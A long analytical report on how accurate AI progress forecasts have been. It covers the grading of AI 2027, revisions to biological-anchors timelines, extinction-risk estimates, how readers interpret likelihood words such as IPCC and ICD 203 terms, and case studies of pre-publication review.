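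Mathematics produced the biggest surprise. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd, who had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027, writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Binder (2026) recounts in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic then proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, using the company's internal models.

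Todd explains that AI progress sped up in 2024, and that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether it would stay on the faster trend or return to the old one. Todd often chose a number halfway between the two, and these forecasts missed because progress stayed on the faster trend. A report that showed both trends separately would have included a line close to the outcome.

Todd finds that AI company leaders, unlike the forecasters who expected too little progress, were slightly too optimistic. Events they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026.

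### Grading *AI 2027*

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their scenario's predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. They had expected the best score on SWE-Bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted.

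Several reasonable choices would have changed the grade. The scenario had 15 quantitative predictions, seven of them about computing power. If each counts equally, progress averaged 75% of the predicted pace, with a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo instead averaged by category, so that computing power wouldn't dominate, and got 58–66%. For the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, progress was at 104% of the pace in a typical run of their 2025 model but 66% of the pace on their published graph. The two figures differ because the graph contained an error.

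A later study also lowered one grade because the scenario had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research at the start of 2025. By the end of the year, the speedup had only reached the scenario's original starting point. In a reply, the AI Futures Project called the new grade arguably too harsh, since AI did improve during the year. But a funder who relied on the original forecast would have been misled about both the starting point and the date.

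The authors judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace, which is weaker evidence. They conceded that a long passage about how companies train models was already true when they published it. A reader objected that another prediction, that companies would update models "frequently", did not specify how often. The authors recorded a clear miss on competition, since they had predicted that the leading American companies would be three to nine months apart and they were within about two months of each other.

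At 65% of the scenario's pace, the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo put it later, from mid-2028 to mid-2030, because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. By July, new data had raised their preliminary grade to about 75%. In September, Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion, compared with $38 billion for the largest AI company in the scenario. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if METR's later report on progress at Anthropic is right, AI's contribution to the speed of AI research in November was five months ahead of the scenario. The February grade of 65% was a fair measure of 2025 but a poor guide to the following year, because extrapolating from it assumed that reality would keep the same pace relative to the scenario.

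### Long-range dates

Forecasts of AI that could transform the economy can't be scored yet, but their revisions are informative. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model used "biological anchors", which are comparisons between the computing needed to train an AI and the computing done by living things. It had three steps:

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI. The estimates ran from about 10²⁴ operations, roughly what a human brain performs by adulthood, to about 10⁴¹, a rough figure for all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. Several anchors in between assumed a neural network of about the brain's power.
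2. Give each estimate a weight according to how plausible it seems.
3. Forecast when somebody could afford that much computation, given falling hardware prices, better algorithms and larger budgets.

"Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors", Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, gave a median of about 2050 for the arrival of transformative AI, with roughly a 15% chance by 2036. In August 2022 Cotra moved the median to about 2040 and raised the chance by 2036 to about 35%. The change came partly from new evidence that larger models kept improving, and partly from a less demanding definition, because Cotra had begun to think that AI able to automate AI research would be transformative enough. Readers can't tell from the two medians how much each contributed. This is a good argument for fixed definitions, since a funder should respond differently to a new definition than to new evidence.

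Cotra has continued to update these forecasts, and the AI Prophecy Index (2025), a public ledger of AI predictions, tracks 12 of them. Cotra came third among the 421 people who made forecasts for 2025, which suggests that the 2020 median reflects the difficulty of forecasting 30 years ahead more than a lack of skill.

The median date that surveyed AI researchers gave for human-level AI also moved earlier, from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in one from 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the question of whether researchers had learned something or were following an old habit of predicting such AI 15 to 25 years ahead. The habit alone can't explain the change, because always predicting the same number of years ahead would have made the date later, not 14 years earlier. But 2047 was 24 years away in 2023, which still fits the habit,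 so later surveys will be a better test.

### Did the stated ranges hold?

A forecast can be sound even if its median is far off, as long as the range around it was wide enough. A 90% range should contain the outcome nine times in ten. For three of the five LEAP forecasts that Todd scored, the outcome fell within Todd's stated range. For the other two, progress was much faster than the range allowed. Five forecasts are too few to tell whether the ranges were overconfident, though the two misses suggest they were. Someone with perfectly calibrated 90% ranges would get three or fewer of five right about 8% of the time, and someone with perfectly calibrated 80% ranges would do so about 26% of the time.

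Other forecasts also underestimated the speed of AI progress. The AI Futures Project had put the probability of the speed-up that METR's report implied at less than 4%. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave the four AI results an average probability of 9.7%. These misses are less independent than they look, because a single unexpected acceleration could have caused most of them. The forecast ranges for AI capabilities were probably too narrow on the fast side, though nobody can yet calculate by how much.

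Forecasts in general have a better record than forecasts of AI progress. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million resolved questions on four platforms. Group probabilities broadly matched how often events happened across 12 subject areas, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential ones. A platform's good average therefore doesn't guarantee that its AI forecasts are calibrated. There is hardly any data on the average accuracy of long-range forecasts. Open Philanthropy looked for a record of them and found that forecasters had rarely stated how confident they were and that most of the forecasts had no simple baseline for comparison.

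### From benchmarks to catastrophe

Some scored questions are close to the harms that safety funders worry about. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, so the median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as always answering 50%. Epoch AI attributes the low weapons forecast mainly to forecasters underestimating how much AI could help people without expertise. These questions measure how dangerous a company judges its models to be, not whether anyone has used them in an attack.

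Nobody can test whether good short-range forecasters are also accurate about catastrophe, because the outcomes are unknown. The institute instead checked whether the tournament's more accurate participants tended to give higher or lower estimates of risk, and found correlations close to zero for every long-term risk it examined. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later.

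The tournament's result is only weak evidence that forecasting skill and risk estimates are unrelated. Thirty-eight questions measure skill poorly, and a noisy measure makes real correlations look smaller. Suppose the true correlation between skill and risk estimates is 0.3, but skill accounts for only a tenth of the variance in people's scores. The observed correlation would then be about 0.09. With 169 people, a correlation is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if it reaches about 0.15, so the institute could easily have missed it.

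Even if skill at predicting AI benchmarks carried over completely to predicting extinction, which skeptics deny, the tournament results might not change the risk estimate much. The experts assigned each of the four AI results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, together they would favor the experts by about 65 to 1, but they probably share a cause, so 3 to 1 is more realistic. A funder who gave equal trust to the AI experts' 3% chance of extinction and the superforecasters' 0.38% would start with an average of 1.7%. Shifting that trust by 3 to 1 would raise the average to 2.3%, and shifting it by 65 to 1 would raise it only to 3%.

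Waiting for the outcome would help even less. No one could score the forecasts after an extinction, and survival to 2100 would favor the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of extinction risk over the experts' 3% by only 1.03 to 1. AI's gold medal at a mathematics olympiad distinguished between the two groups' forecasts far more.

Questions that resolve sooner can narrow the gap a little. The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030 and includes whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. A "yes" would favor the experts by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favor the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1. But either answer would be evidence about timelines, and someone can expect AGI soon and still think it will be safe.

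Forecasters can also make a distant question scorable by asking what other people will later think of it, but the answer then means something different. LEAP asked panelists, in effect, to predict how the panel would eventually judge the speed of AI progress, and the institute first reported the answers as if they were probabilities of each speed. titotal, a critic of *AI 2027*, explained the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose someone is 90% sure that progress will be slow but expects a fifth of the panel to misjudge it, whether or not it is slow. That person should predict that 74% of the panel will call progress slow. The institute corrected the wording of its report but maintained that the mistake didn't affect the main findings.

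Automated forecasters may ease one of these limits. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as superforecasters on its standard questions. They could also answer enough questions to reveal whether they exaggerate rare risks. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers do not yet know how this skill declines on less traditional questions, such as how one event would change the chances of another. Until they do, a funder has no more reason to rely on an AI's estimate of extinction risk than on a superforecaster's.

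## Do readers understand fixed likelihood words as intended?

An accurate forecast helps a funder only if the funder understands roughly the probability the forecaster meant. Likelihood scales are meant to ensure this, and psychologists have tested several of them on thousands of people. Readers who see only a likelihood word often miss its intended range, even when they can look up the definition. They do better when the same sentence also gives the probability.

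### Tests of the IPCC's words

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, gave 223 people 13 sentences, most taken directly from the IPCC's 2007 report. The participants came from the University of Illinois community, and 60% were students. For each sentence, they estimated the probability its authors had in mind and the lowest and highest values those authors could have meant. Some saw only the words, some could also open the IPCC's table of definitions, and the rest saw a numerical range beside each word.

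| Phrase | IPCC range | Median estimate without numbers in the sentence | Median estimate with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence contained no numbers, the median reader gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same probability. A quarter of the participants thought "very likely" meant less than 70%. Adding numbers to the text cut the share of estimates outside the IPCC's range from 53% to 41%.

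Awkward sentences may explain some of the trouble with the low-likelihood terms. The researchers rewrote four of the sentences to get enough examples, and three of these became double negatives, such as a statement that it is unlikely that future cyclones will not become more intense.

Later tests with different samples gave similar results. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) summarizes a 2012 survey of Americans by Budescu, Por and Broomell. Respondents' best estimates fell within the IPCC's range 21% of the time when they saw only the words, 19% when they could consult the table and 30% when the numbers were in the text. The average estimates for "unlikely" and "likely" were only ten points apart, at 44% and 54%.

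*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes the largest test, which collected almost 11,000 valid responses to eight IPCC sentences from 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. In every sample, readers interpreted the words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Adding numbers to the text raised the share of estimates within the right range from 27% to 40% and made the words' meanings more similar across languages. Readers who had only a link to the table opened it about one time in eight.

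Copying the IPCC's table into the front matter of an AI report would therefore probably do little to change how readers interpret the words. But even when the sentence included the numbers, 60% of the estimates were outside the range. This may be partly because the scale's ranges overlap and "very likely" starts at 90%, which is higher than many people expect.

In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) set the range for each likelihood word according to how American participants interpreted it, then tested the ranges against estimates from British and Australian participants. Between 41% and 50% of those estimates fell within the new ranges, compared with 25–27% for the IPCC's.

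Some of that gain is automatic, because the new ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are wider and so easier to hit. A scale based on ordinary usage also works poorly for forecasters. In one version "likely" covers 45–65%, so an author could call an event likely while thinking it probably wouldn't happen. In both versions "very unlikely" covers 0–15%, where most of the disagreement about AI catastrophe lies.

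Budescu recommended that the IPCC redraw the boundaries of its likelihood terms, remove the overlaps and print a numerical range with every term. The IPCC kept its 2010 scale for the sixth assessment.

### The same word on different scales

A reader who has learned one scale can still misread a report that uses another. US intelligence analysts follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) usually called ICD 203. Its scale has seven ranges, which, unlike the IPCC's, overlap only at their boundaries. The British ranges below are those Ho and colleagues found in use at the UK's Defence Intelligence in 2015.

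| Phrase | IPCC | ICD 203 | UK Defence Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% | 75–85% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% | 55–70% |
| About even | 33–66% | 45–55% | No such term |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% | 15–20% |
| Very (or highly) unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% | Below 10% |
| Lowest separate term | 0–1% | 1–5% | None |

An American analyst would call a 40% chance "unlikely", a climate scientist "about as likely as not", and a British analyst a "realistic possibility". The British scale has no term for a 22% chance.

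When Bengio's team writes that AI "will likely" automate many cognitive tasks, a civil servant trained in intelligence may think of 55%, while one who works on climate may think of at least 66%. Adopting either field's scale would make the team's meaning clear, but readers used to the other scale could still misread the word unless they noticed the difference.

Some intelligence officers dislike the ICD 203 scale. A writer in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, calls it restrictive and cumbersome, and recalls debates over whether something was "likely" or "very likely" when the customer only needed to know that it was "likely, and more than probable". On the scale, "likely" and "probable" mean the same thing. The writer may be right that a quick phone call doesn't need seven categories, but the example also supports defining the words.

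### How should researchers measure agreement?

Wintle and colleagues tested the ICD 203 scale on 924 people, about half of them Australians. The participants read eight statements from US intelligence reports and gave a lowest, best and highest estimate of what each author meant. Wintle and colleagues randomly assigned them to one of four formats:

| Format | Best estimates within the ICD 203 range | Average overlap with the range |
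|---|---|---|
| Word only | 59% | 32% |
| Link to the full table | 64% | 39% |
| Range appears when the cursor is over the word | 65% | 40% |
| Range in brackets after the word | 82% | 66% |

Fewer than half of the people with a link to the table opened it. The brackets worked much better, probably because readers didn't have to open anything to see them. Readers also agreed with this scale far more often than with the IPCC's, perhaps because its ranges are simpler, although the sentences and samples also differed.

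The overlap figures depend on a disputed formula. If a reader thinks "very unlikely" means 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 points and together span 19, so Wintle and colleagues count this as 53% agreement. Other researchers objected that the formula penalizes readers for being precise. Someone who takes "roughly even" to mean 45–55%, when the official range is 40–60%, scores 50% even though their range is entirely inside the official one. The critics instead divided the overlap by the width of the reader's own range, which gives that person 100% and the first reader 71%.

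The critics' formula has the opposite weakness, because it gives a perfect score to a reader who thinks "likely" means exactly 79% and doesn't know it could also mean 56%. But when they applied it to the same data, agreement rose in every format and brackets still had the advantage. Brackets also did better on readers' best estimates. That measure is the most useful for spending decisions, because a funder would usually put a best estimate into a budget calculation.

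Another experiment tested NATO's scale, on which "unlikely" means 10–40% and "likely" means 60–90%. The 1,202 Canadian and American participants read an intelligence forecast about whether half of a group of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive. All of them had just seen the scale, though some saw a version without numbers. Among those whose forecast gave the likelihood only as a word, the median estimate was about 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely".

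Forecasts with only a number produced as much agreement as forecasts with both a number and a word, whether the researchers measured agreement by best estimates, distance from the middle of the range or overlap. If the aim is to convey a probability, the word may add nothing or even do harm. In a separate test about the side effects of a cancer treatment, people overestimated the risk far more when they saw a word such as "common" with "up to 1 in 10" than when they saw only the number.

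### What "unlikely" suggests besides a probability

Readers who understand the probability correctly can still draw the wrong conclusion from the word. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 people that compared "unlikely" with phrases such as "a small probability".

In the first experiment, people thought "unlikely" meant about 19% on average and "a small possibility" about 15%. When they completed a sentence about a possible flood, 91% of those who read "unlikely" chose a reason why the flood wouldn't happen, compared with 21% of those who read "a small possibility". In the second experiment, 48% thought a scientist who called a temperature rise "unlikely" was disagreeing with other scientists, but only 22% thought so when the scientist said "a small possibility".

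A later experiment gave 802 people one of four versions of an IPCC projection about 3°C of warming and asked how many of 100 scientists would agree with it:

| Wording | Average number of scientists | Readers who focused on the warming happening |
|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely | 42 | 34% |
| There is a small probability | 59 | 75% |
| There is a 10–33% probability | 62 | 79% |
| It is likely that it will not happen | 40 | 39% |

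The wording did not significantly affect how worried these readers were, although it did in another experiment. The effect on perceived consensus also weakened or disappeared when the projections exceeded what people already expected. This matters for AI because a forecast of catastrophe will exceed what many readers expect. Juanchich and colleagues cite stronger evidence about behavior from a computer game, in which players were less likely to evacuate when told that a landslide was "unlikely" than when told that it had "a small probability".

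Juanchich says in University of Essex's *Public trust in science undermined by IPCC risk language* (2025) that communities can't safely ignore a 20% chance of extreme sea-level rise. The same is true of AI catastrophe at much lower probabilities. But "a small probability" also influences readers, by directing their attention to the disaster. An author who fears AI could use that phrase for a 5% chance, while a skeptic could call the same chance "unlikely". Numbers had a similar effect to "a small probability", so using them instead of words can't remove this influence entirely, but a standard could at least stop each author from choosing the wording that suits their own view.

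Results also vary between samples, which affects how much a funder should worry. Readers took "unlikely" to mean 19% on average in Juanchich's first experiment, but 44% in the 2012 survey. Such a large gap probably reflects the participants and tasks as well as the word. In the NATO test, about 11% of the people who saw only a word answered within a percentage point of 50% and gave almost no range around it, perhaps because they could not turn the word into a number. When the researchers excluded everyone who had answered about 50%, the medians for both words moved back into NATO's ranges.

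Foundation staff would probably do better than the general public, because people who are good with numbers followed the scales more closely in both intelligence tests. In an older questionnaire, 240 US intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers agreed reasonably well on what "likely" and "probable" meant, though the policy officers consistently gave lower numbers. They disagreed about "possible" and "might", which are similar to the "plausible" and "could not rule out" found in AI reports. Fixed definitions would help most with these vaguer terms.

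### Do numbers make a forecaster more credible?

Some forecasters avoid numbers because they expect readers to blame them more for a precise forecast that turns out wrong. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, tested this with 258 people and then again with 601. Participants imagined following a financial adviser's forecast about whether a stock would rise substantially. The adviser gave the chance of a rise either in words ("unlikely" or "likely") or as a number (about 20% or 70% in the first test, 25% or 75% in the second). After learning what the stock did, participants rated the adviser's accuracy, the credit or blame the adviser deserved, and how much they would trust the adviser in future.

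| Adviser's forecast | Stock rose | Stock fell |
|---|---|---|
| Low chance of a rise | The number was more credible | The word was more credible |
| High chance of a rise | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Collins and Mandel attribute the reversal to the advice readers infer. "Unlikely" sounds like a recommendation not to buy, so the adviser gets credit if the stock falls and blame if it rises. "A 20% chance" conveys the probability more clearly but the recommendation less clearly. Once the researchers accounted for how well the implied advice had worked out, the accuracy of the stated probability was almost unrelated to credibility.

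If the same pattern holds for AI, forecasters have a reason to describe small risks in words. A disaster with a 5% chance won't happen in 19 cases out of 20, and in those cases the forecaster who said "unlikely" looks better than the one who said "5%", who benefits only if the disaster happens. The pattern may not carry over, though, because people want a stock to rise and don't want a catastrophe.

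Collins and Mandel recommend stating the probability as a number and giving the advice separately, with reasons, much as the Peer Review Bulletin separates science from policy.

### Why small risks need numbers

Likelihood words work worst for the small probabilities that matter most in AI safety. If one forecaster puts the risk of a catastrophe at 5% and another at 0.5%, both can call it "very unlikely" or "extremely unlikely" (0–5%) on the IPCC's scale. The second could choose "exceptionally unlikely" (0–1%), but the broader terms would still be correct because the ranges overlap. On the ICD 203 scale, 5% is at the top of the lowest range, and 0.5% is below the bottom of the scale.

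The safeguard from the break-even example removes a tenth of the risk of a $1 trillion disaster. It would save an expected $5 billion if the disaster's probability is 5%, but $500 million if it is 0.5%. If the safeguard cost $1 billion, a funder should buy it under the first estimate but not the second. A funder told only that the disaster is "very unlikely" can't tell which estimate applies.

A misreading could cost even more. In the 2009 experiment, the median reader took "very unlikely" to mean 17%, even with the numbers in the text. Someone who read a 0.5% risk that way would value the safeguard at $17 billion, 34 times too much. Someone else might take the same phrase as advice to ignore the risk and pay nothing.

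Readers also interpret probability words differently depending on the severity of the event, so "very unlikely" may suggest one number for a software failure and another for human extinction. The NATO test found no difference between forecasts that described lives saved and those that described lives lost, but both involved the same number of lives, so it didn't test the effect of severity.

More words could in principle solve the problem. Wintle and colleagues suggest reserving some for 0–5% or even 0–1%, but warn that readers may struggle to remember more than seven categories. Their participants assigned "almost no chance" a higher probability than its ICD 203 range of 1–5%. Numbers can express any low probability without new vocabulary. But none of these experiments tested whether readers properly distinguish 5% from 0.5%, so the case for using numbers for such low probabilities rests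 on arithmetic and on how badly the words perform.

### Do numbers suggest false precision?

A figure such as 3% can look like a measurement when it is only a group's best guess. Canadian intelligence analysts raised this objection when their manager, Alan Barnes, introduced numerical probabilities in a reform that ran from 2004 to 2011. To make the numbers look less scientific, the unit avoided percentages and wrote "very unlikely (1/10)" instead. Wintle and colleagues report that, according to Barnes, the analysts got used to the numbers and people paid more attention to the judgments behind them. Because Barnes was describing his own reform, his account is better evidence that a unit can work this way than that forecasts improved.

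A range answers the objection better than a word does, because a forecast's author can make it as wide as the evidence requires. In their 2009 experiment, Budescu and colleagues gave some participants narrower ranges than others. For "very likely", participants given narrower ranges allowed a typical spread of 11 points, compared with 23 for the others, so readers had noticed how precise the forecast was. With a bare word, readers have to guess both the probability and its precision, and Budescu and colleagues suspect that these guesses often differ by more than forecast authors' opinions do.

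An author who believes the chance is 70–80% should write that range rather than the standard one for "likely". In "likely (66–100%)", the numbers only define "likely", but a reader could easily think they describe the uncertainty of this particular forecast. It also helps to give both ends of the range, since people interpreted "0–33%" more accurately than "below 33%".

A range still doesn't tell readers why the author is unsure. Under *ICD 203*, analysts should explain what causes the uncertainty and how their judgment depends on assumptions, and an AI forecast needs the same explanation beside its numbers. For the extinction estimates from the 2022 tournament, a short version could read:

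> The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. These estimates are judgments, and there are no comparable past events to check them against. The evidence is limited, and agreement is low.

Journalists may quote the 3% and leave out everything after it. They could just as easily quote "very unlikely" without its definition, which would leave a funder with no number to use in a calculation.

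## Does review before publication catch errors that public criticism misses?

A forecast can state its probabilities clearly and still get them wrong. Supporters of formal rules expect reviewers to catch such mistakes before anyone relies on the forecast, while supporters of open models expect the public to find them soon afterward. Four forecasts have good enough records to compare the two approaches. In the best-documented case, reviewers noticed warning signs before publication, but the authors kept the error, and outsiders later found its cause.

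| Forecast | Who checked it before release | What got through | Who exposed it | Time until correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC's date for the loss of Himalayan glaciers (2007) | Outside experts and governments | A date with no sound source | Glaciologists and journalists | Nearly three years |
| US Reactor Safety Study (1975) | Agencies, physicists and critics, on a public draft | Error ranges that were too narrow | A committee that the regulator appointed | A little over three years |
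| *AI 2027* timeline model (2025) | Draft readers, few of whom opened the model | A coding bug and a fragile growth curve | An online critic, titotal | Two months to the critique, eight to a public note on the bug |
| Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI (2021) | Invited reviewers, who published their comments after its release | Unknown | Nobody yet | None |

These cases can't show how often each kind of review works, because forecasts become famous for the errors that got through. A mistake that a reviewer fixes in a draft usually leaves no trace.

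### The glacier that would melt by 2035

In its 2007 volume on the impacts of climate change, the IPCC put the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 "and perhaps sooner" at "very high". In the next sentence, it forecast that their area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year, which is an 80% loss rather than a disappearance. The glaciers also cover only about 33,000 square kilometres, a third of the area that was forecast to remain in 2035.

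In *Drilling Down*, Banerjee and Collins (2010) traced the second sentence to a 1996 paper by the glaciologist V. M. Kotlyakov. Kotlyakov was writing about all the world's glaciers outside the polar regions, and his date was 2350. A 1999 article in the Indian environmental magazine *Down to Earth* turned this into a forecast for the Himalaya in 2035. The article also attributed the disappearance claim to an unpublished report that contained no such claim.

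The IPCC's authors seem to have copied the magazine's text and its table of shrinking glaciers, since both tables contain the same division error. The Pindari Glacier retreated 2,840 metres in 121 years, or about 23 metres a year, but both tables give 135, the result of dividing by 21. The source that the IPCC cited, a report by the conservation group WWF, has the correct rate and doesn't contain the 500,000 figure.

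The error was large. Cogley, Kargel and colleagues (2010) calculated that, for the forecast to be right, the glaciers would have to lose ice 25 times as fast between 1999 and 2035 as they had between 1960 and 1999.

Reviewers had two chances to catch it. Six experts reviewed the section in the first draft, and none of them criticized the claim. The second draft drew sharper comments:

| Reviewer | Objection | Authors' reply | Change to the text |
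|---|---|---|---|
| David Saltz, Ben Gurion University | The glaciers disappear in one sentence and cover 100,000 km² in the next | They had "missed to clarify this one" | None |
| Hayley Fowler, Newcastle University | Some glaciers in the western Himalaya seem to be growing, with papers to support this | They couldn't get hold of the papers and would consider them for the final version | None |
| Clair Hanson, IPCC support staff | The section has only one reference | They had added more | Two more references, one of them the WWF report |
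| Government of Japan | Two queries about how probable the melting was | They had made "appropriate revisions" | The word "likely" before "shrink" |

Hanson's request for better sources led to a wrong citation. Banerjee and Collins speculate that one author pasted in the magazine's text without a citation and another, hurrying to answer the comment, attached the nearest report on the same subject. They also counted eight comments that the authors answered by saying they had revised the section, but in five of those cases the text had not changed.

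India's government had more success with the Summary for Policymakers. It called the conclusion "very drastic" and asked the authors to support it or delete it. The authors cut the boxes from the summary and shortened the text. The IPCC (2010) later listed the error as appearing only in the long chapter and a technical summary. The objection therefore seems to have worked only on the pages that governments had to approve, not on those they accepted whole.

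The UN and the IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, to examine the IPCC's procedures. The council's *Climate change assessments* found that, in the glacier case, the IPCC authors had not carefully considered good comments and the review editors had not made them do so. The chapter on Asia had drawn 1,553 comments over two drafts, all of which needed a written answer. The council proposed that review editors pick out the most serious objections and that authors answer those in detail. It also pointed out that the review editors weren't independent, because the people in charge of each volume chose them.

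The IPCC's fixed vocabulary had not helped either. "The likelihood is very high" is not a phrase on its scale, although journalists read it as one. In the same volume's summary, the council found that authors had given "high confidence", which then meant an 8 in 10 chance of being right, to statements that had little evidence or were too vague to refute.

At least one IPCC author knew enough to correct the date. Georg Kaser, a glaciologist and lead author on a different volume, says he warned about the paragraph in 2006, before publication. Climate Audit's *Glaciers and Sunday in England* (2010) quotes a newspaper in which Murari Lal, a lead author of the Asia chapter, denied receiving the warning. Whoever is right, a private letter was a poor safeguard because nobody else could see whether anyone working on the chapter had answered it.

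The claim stayed in print for nearly three years. According to Carbon Brief's *Glaciergate a year on*, the geographer Graham Cogley was among the first scientists to warn of the error. The IPCC announced an investigation on 18 January 2010 (Hood 2010, *In new row, UN climate body to probe Himalayan glacier forecast*). Two days later, it expressed regret that its authors had not properly applied its standards of evidence. In early February, readers could still download the section with no indication of the error.

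Carbon Brief adds that critics then searched the whole 938-page volume and found no other substantial mistake. This suggests that the authors were careful, and perhaps the reviewers too, though nobody can tell how many errors the reviewers removed. The published comments also let the council see who had objected, how the authors had replied and where the process had failed.

### The error ranges of the Reactor Safety Study

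The glacier date was a single false statement that one good source could refute. Understated uncertainty is harder to spot because it is spread across a whole calculation. The classic case is the Reactor Safety Study, which the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen led for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

Rasmussen's team had too few serious accidents to estimate the risk from past cases, a problem that AI forecasters share. They broke possible accidents into chains of smaller failures, such as a burst pipe followed by a pump that doesn't start, then estimated a probability for each failure and multiplied the probabilities together. They put the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The executive summary compared the danger to the public with that from meteorites.

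The team released a draft for comment in 1974. A study group of the American Physical Society reviewed it and found that it had left out most of the cancers that contaminated land would cause over the following decades. The final version, published in October 1975, raised the estimate.

Review before publication did not correct the error ranges in Rasmussen's reactor safety study. Critics in Congress and elsewhere kept objecting to the study, and in 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed a committee under the physicist Harold Lewis to examine it. The committee reported in September 1978 that it could not tell whether the study's estimate of the meltdown probability was too high or too low, but was certain that the study had understated the uncertainty. Its reasons included thin data, poor statistics and inconsistent handling of uncertainty from one step of the analysis to the next.

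Failures with a shared cause show how this can happen. Suppose each of two backup pumps fails once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million attempts. If every failure is caused by a flood that disables both, they fail together once in 1,000. When Rasmussen's team didn't know how strongly failures were linked, they often took the geometric mean of the two extremes, which here is about 1 in 32,000. This compromise is convenient, but no evidence about pumps supports it. An estimate built from several such guesses can look precise even though its inputs are uncertain by a factor of 1,000.

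Lewis's committee thought the method was sound and wanted the NRC to use it more, but found the calculations very hard to follow. It also found that the executive summary described the report poorly and had lent itself to misuse.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary, stopped treating the overall risk figure as reliable and agreed that the original peer review had been inadequate. Two months later, part of the reactor core at Three Mile Island melted. If American power reactors had run for about 500 reactor-years by then, Rasmussen's central estimate implied a 2.5% chance of a meltdown in that time. One accident can't prove the estimate wrong, but it is consistent with the committee's complaint.

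Unlike ordinary draft readers, the Lewis committee had about a year, a mandate covering the whole calculation and no stake in the result, and the regulator that had sponsored the study was obliged to respond. Its review came after publication, so it doesn't clearly support either side of the argument between formal review and public criticism. Following pressure from public critics, the committee gave an answer that the NRC couldn't easily dismiss.

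### Who read the *AI 2027* timeline model?

*AI 2027* reported that hundreds of people had read drafts of its scenario, but hardly any of them seem to have looked at the separate timeline model that came with it. One team member later estimated that the model had received about 5% as much effort as the scenario. The team did ask a few professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch to examine the model, mainly so that they could supply their own values for its inputs.

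*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) reports medians of 2028 and 2027, from the more detailed of its model's two versions, for the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that does all the coding work of a leading company's best engineer far faster and more cheaply. FutureSearch's median was 2032. The reviewers had exposed a disagreement about the inputs that shifted the median by several years, but none of them raised the objections to the model's structure that titotal published in June 2025.

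The main objection concerned how fast AI's task length grows. The model started from tasks that take a person 15 minutes, which AI could complete with 80% success, and assumed that this length would first double in 4.5 months. Under exponential growth, every later doubling also takes 4.5 months. Lifland gave 45% of the weight, and Jurkovic 40%, to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before: 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.65 and so on. The time needed for n doublings is

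4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) months.

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks toward zero and the total approaches 45 months without ever passing it. The task length t months after the start is therefore

15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58),

which becomes infinite at 45 months, near the end of 2028. The starting length appears only as a multiplier, so changing it can't move that date. The table shows how long AI would take to reach tasks of ten working years, Lifland's median requirement for a superhuman coder, before counting any help that AI gives to AI research:

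| Task length at the start | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

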